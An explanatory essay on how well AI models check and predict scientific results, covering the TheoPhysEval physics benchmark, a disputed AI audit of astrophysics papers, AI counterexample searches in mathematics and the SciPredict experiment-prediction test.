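For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 research problems in theoretical physics, with solutions, from specialists. Each answer had to be easy to verify, hard to guess and not already published. Many contributors altered a calculation from one of their recent papers. One problem is to find the four-dimensional equivalent of a published result about black holes in five-dimensional spacetime. An author of the original paper needed about a day to solve it, and the team estimates that other experts would have needed several days.

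Physicists can write the same formula in many ways, so the team avoided AI judges and had nearly every problem end in a number. Grading meant checking each answer against the experts' solution, so the grades could only be as accurate as those solutions.

One of the simpler problems shows how an expert's solution could go wrong. A population of microbes fluctuates at random, with a mean of 1 and a variance of 1. The task is to find the sample volume needed for a 95% chance of containing at least one cell under each of two models of how crowding slows growth, and then give the ratio of the two volumes.

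In the first model, the population follows an exponential distribution, and the chance that a sample of volume V contains no cells is 1/(1 + V). This equals 5% when V is 19. In the second model, very small populations are more common, so V has to be about 61, or 3.2 times as large, to reach the same 5%.

Suppose a physicist calculated the strength of the random fluctuations for the first model and kept it for the second, adjusting only the population limit to get the right mean. The second volume would then be about 13 and the ratio 0.7. Every later step would be consistent with the mistake, and a ratio of 0.7 doesn't look wrong. But anyone who suspected a mistake could find it quickly by checking the second population's variance, which would be 0.57 instead of 1.

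### How the disputes were settled

Tabarrok (2026), in *Astra Held Its Ground (Truth)*, quotes Suvrat Raju, a physicist who helped coordinate the study, on the real disputes. The team first scored GPT-6 Astra in the high eighties. When the team looked into the apparent mistakes, the models, especially GPT-6 Astra, kept rejecting the experts' answers as wrong. The team then went back to the experts, several of whom found subtle errors deep in their calculations. After they corrected these, GPT-6 Astra's answers matched theirs, and its score rose to 49 out of 50.

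A score in the late eighties implies about six apparent mistakes, so the model was right in about five of those six disputes.

The experts settled each case with their own recalculations, and the model's answer only gave them a reason to look. Tabarrok therefore goes too far in concluding that the AI's answers had become the standard for testing the experts. An expert who knows the model's answer may stop checking as soon as a correction produces it. But these answers are hard to reach by accident, so a match after correcting a specific error is strong evidence that the answer is right.

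The rechecking began with the models' apparent mistakes, so nobody would have had a reason to investigate cases where an expert and a model made the same error. Some contributors had also used AI tools to solve their problems, which makes shared errors more likely.

### Disputes that the models lost

The table shows how many of the 50 problems each model solved according to the final answers. Each model attempted the full set once with web search and once without.

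| Model | With web search | Without web search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 46 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 25 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 |

The experts were right far more often in disagreements with the weaker models. On the black hole problem, Gemini and GLM found the original paper and used its five-dimensional formulas without adapting them to four dimensions. GLM also made a sign error early in a set of linked problems about electrons in materials, and the error spread through the set.

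GPT-6 Astra was also sometimes wrong when it contradicted the experts. Without web search, it rejected two problems as impossible, but it solved both with search. A model's disagreement with an expert is therefore a reason to recheck the solution, but not to change it.

The one problem that GPT-6 Astra failed with web search shows a plot of a curve and asks for a differential equation that produces it. The expert's equation was:

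f′(t) = D<sup>1/5</sup>f(t) − 5D<sup>1/3</sup>f(t) + 500f(t − 1) + 550

D<sup>1/5</sup> and D<sup>1/3</sup> are fractional derivatives, which extend differentiating once or twice to differentiating a fractional number of times. The equation also depends on the value of f one unit of time earlier. Chandra and colleagues acknowledge that the equation stretches the term "differential equation" and may seem unfair. They would have accepted any equation that fitted the curve, but no model found one.

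Two other problems left a convention unspecified, so more than one answer was defensible. The team accepted the variants it had seen in the models' answers. The disagreement came from the questions, so rechecking the calculations would not have settled it.

### An audit that reported 872 errors in astrophysics

In November 2026, the engineer and entrepreneur Casey Handmer announced that an audit using Claude Opus 5.5 had found 872 major errors in published astrophysics papers. Durrett, a computer scientist who works with astronomers, argues that the AI, not the papers' authors, made many of these errors (*In defense of astrophysics*, 2026).

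The announcement gave the impression of a much broader check than the one that produced the 872 errors:

| Stage | Papers |
|---|---|
| Indexed | About 150,000 |
| Screened for superficial problems | 50,269 |
| Checked in detail | 659 |

The screening looked for signs of carelessness or fraud, such as leftover chatbot phrases, text shared with other papers, retractions and forgotten "TODO" notes, and found very little wrong. The detailed check covered the 200 most-cited papers and 459 added later. All 872 alleged errors came from these 659 papers, an average of 1.3 per paper.

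#### A disputed calibration

Durrett asked Paul Torrey, a computational astrophysicist at the University of Virginia, to look at a few of the alleged errors in papers he knew. The first concerned a 2015 paper by Ma, Hopkins and colleagues about galaxies' metallicity, the share of their gas made up of elements heavier than helium. More massive galaxies tend to have higher metallicity, and the paper reported that its simulations matched how this relationship had changed over cosmic time.

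Astronomers usually estimate a galaxy's metallicity from the brightness of particular colours in its light. Different calibrations for converting brightness into metallicity can give results that differ several-fold. One objection in the audit was that the paper's agreement with observations relied on mixing calibrations for galaxies at different distances. This is a reasonable concern because astronomers see distant galaxies as they were long ago, so some of the apparent change in metallicity over time may come from the change in calibration.

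Torrey thought the paper was perhaps generous in saying that the simulations matched observations, but that it had evidence for the claim and had not made an error. He also criticized the audit's suggested correction as barely readable and as giving too much weight to PP04, a calibration from 2004. The field generally avoids relying on PP04, with good scientific reason, because individual calibrations have known uncertainties. Similarly, the scientists in Kim and colleagues' study complained most often that AI reviewers ignored the conventions of a subfield.

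Torrey had no obvious motive to defend the 2015 paper, since he had co-written a paper critical of its claim. He accepts the audit's point that the evidence for the match is imperfect, and objects only to calling the claim an error for that reason.

#### An objection that arithmetic could test

The fourth alleged error, in a 2018 paper on simulating supernovae, is easier to test. A supernova pushes the surrounding gas outward in all directions, and in the exploding star's frame of reference these pushes should cancel out. According to the audit, the simulation method boosts the push on each neighbouring patch of gas separately, which would break the exact cancellation claimed in the paper.

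Suppose two patches receive pushes of +10 and −10, which add up to zero. If the method then doubles the first push and triples the second, they become +20 and −30, and the total is −10. A programmer could check whether the method does this by adding up the pushes in a test simulation. Deciding whether it is an error in the paper would also require checking the paper's exact claim about what cancels.

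#### How far a few examples can go

Torrey examined only a few of the 872 alleged errors, and he chose papers he already knew. Even if he had picked three at random and all three had been false alarms, the share of false alarms in the full list could still be as low as about 30%. His examples show that a specialist would reject some of the claims on the list, but not how many.

AI systems in Zubeldia and colleagues' test raised many false objections to astrophysicists' mathematics, which also suggests caution about the audit's total, though those systems used older models. Specialists could estimate the audit's share of false alarms to within about ten percentage points by judging 100 randomly chosen entries. At least two specialists would need to judge each entry, because they might disagree about when a generous claim becomes an error.

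### Errors in published mathematics

Mathematicians have had better results with AI checks. In *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?*, Castillo-Ramirez (2026) reports using AI to check a few dozen published papers in areas he works on. It flagged mistakes in five of them, and he confirmed all five himself. In some cases, the AI had found a counterexample to a theorem as stated.

One mistake was in a 2023 paper he wrote with his former student Ramón Ruiz-Medina, in the proof of a theorem about transformations that respect a set's symmetries. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol found that the proof wrongly described the kernels of some of these transformations (a kernel records which elements a transformation sends to the same place). According to its answer, the theorem still seemed to hold with the correct description. Ruiz-Medina had independently found the same mistake a few months earlier.

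All five flags were correct, but a sample this small is statistically compatible with a true precision of only about 50%. Castillo-Ramirez also notes that he doesn't know how many mistakes the AI missed in the other papers, so his experience gives no detection rate.

#### Counts from nearly 800 papers

A larger search appears in Proofs and Prompts' *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026), an article by Tim Gehrunger, a mathematician at ETH Zurich. Gehrunger and his colleagues had GPT-6.1 Sol extract the main theorems from recent papers and look for explicit counterexamples. They then sorted the papers by how serious the problems were:

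| Result | January 2025 to July 2026 (656 papers) | August and September 2026 (137 papers) |
|---|---|---|
| No counterexample found | 35.7% | 60.6% |
| Edge case: the meaning is clear, but the literal wording has a gap | 27.9% | 21.9% |
| Minor: an error with a simple repair | 30.5% | 16.1% |
| Major: a central claim needs reworking | 5.9% | 1.5% |

The share of papers with major errors fell from 39 out of 656 to 2 out of 137. At the earlier rate, the newer group would have had about eight such papers, so the drop is probably not due to chance.

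Gehrunger thinks the most likely explanation is that some authors now run an AI check and fix what it finds before releasing a paper. He says it is also possible that more of the recent papers are partly AI-written, and that errors in AI-written arguments may be harder for a model to detect. We can't tell from the counts alone which explanation is right. Specialists could check a sample of the papers in which the model found nothing, to see whether it missed more errors in the newer ones.

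### Why mathematics settles disputes faster

Suppose a paper states that n² + n + 41 is prime for every whole number n, and a model objects that the formula gives 1,681, or 41 × 41, when n is 40. Anyone can check this in a minute, and the paper's author can't reply that the field prefers different data or that the claim was only slightly overstated.

Castillo-Ramirez says the main advantage of asking for counterexamples is that he can verify one in a few minutes, whereas confirming every proof in a paper could take weeks. He recommends formal proof checking when every step needs to be certain, but considers it too slow and expensive for most papers.

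The disputes in *TheoPhysEval* took more work because experts had to search long calculations for their own mistakes, but both sides still had to arrive at the same number. Torrey and the audit had no such test in the metallicity dispute. A simulation never matches observations perfectly, and astronomers have not agreed on how close it must come to count as a match. They must also judge which measurements to trust, and they can't settle that from the paper that made the claim.

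Mathematicians can still disagree about how much a mistake matters. Nearly two-thirds of the older papers in Gehrunger's study had a counterexample, but most of these were edge cases or had a simple repair. Deciding that an author's meaning was clear despite the literal wording requires a judgment much like Torrey's.

A valid counterexample can also draw attention away from a more important mistake. A mathematician who posts as theHigherGeometer (2026) received a correct counterexample to a lemma in a paper they had co-written, and suspected, without confirmation, that the sender had used AI. The main result in that section didn't need the lemma. The sender had missed an earlier mistake in the description of a key definition that every later result used. theHigherGeometer thought that anyone who understood the basic material should have noticed that mistake first, but the journal's referee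 had apparently missed it too.

### Predicting the results of experiments

An experiment can also settle a disagreement, but it is often slow and expensive. A scientist deciding whether to run one needs to know how far to trust a prediction.

In *SciPredict*, Sehwag, Lau and colleagues tested this with 405 questions based on physics, chemistry and biology experiments published after March 2025. Each question describes an experiment and asks for its outcome as a multiple-choice answer, a number or a short text. They gave the questions to 15 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and to a separate group of domain specialists.

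The models were right 14% to 26% of the time and the specialists about 20%, so the best models did slightly better. AI judges graded the short texts against rubrics written by experts, which may have introduced some error.

The team also asked specialists and models to rate how feasible it was to predict each outcome without running the experiment, and how likely their answer was to be correct. Specialists were correct about 5% of the time when they judged a question infeasible and about 80% of the time when they judged it feasible. The models were correct only about 20% of the time even when they gave high ratings for both feasibility and confidence.

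As a simplified example, suppose a specialist answers 100 questions and judges 20 of them feasible. At the reported rates, the specialist would get 16 of those 20 right and 4 of the other 80, for a total of 20. A model might also get 20 right overall, but only about 4 of its 20 most confident predictions would be correct. A laboratory could use the specialist's predictions on the 20 feasible questions to decide which experiments to skip, but it would have little reason to trust the model's top 20.

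The models were also poor at identifying the background information they needed. Information chosen by experts raised their accuracy by 1.2% to 5.8%, depending on the model. When the models wrote their own background notes first, their accuracy usually fell, because the notes often contained misleading assumptions or irrelevant details.

Some of the specialists' advantage may have come from already knowing the results. A specialist who had read the published study, or heard about it at a conference, would probably rate the question feasible and answer it correctly. The models didn't have this advantage, because Sehwag and colleagues chose studies published after the models' training data ended. The models are also about a year old, and newer ones may be better at separating their reliable predictions from their unreliable ones.
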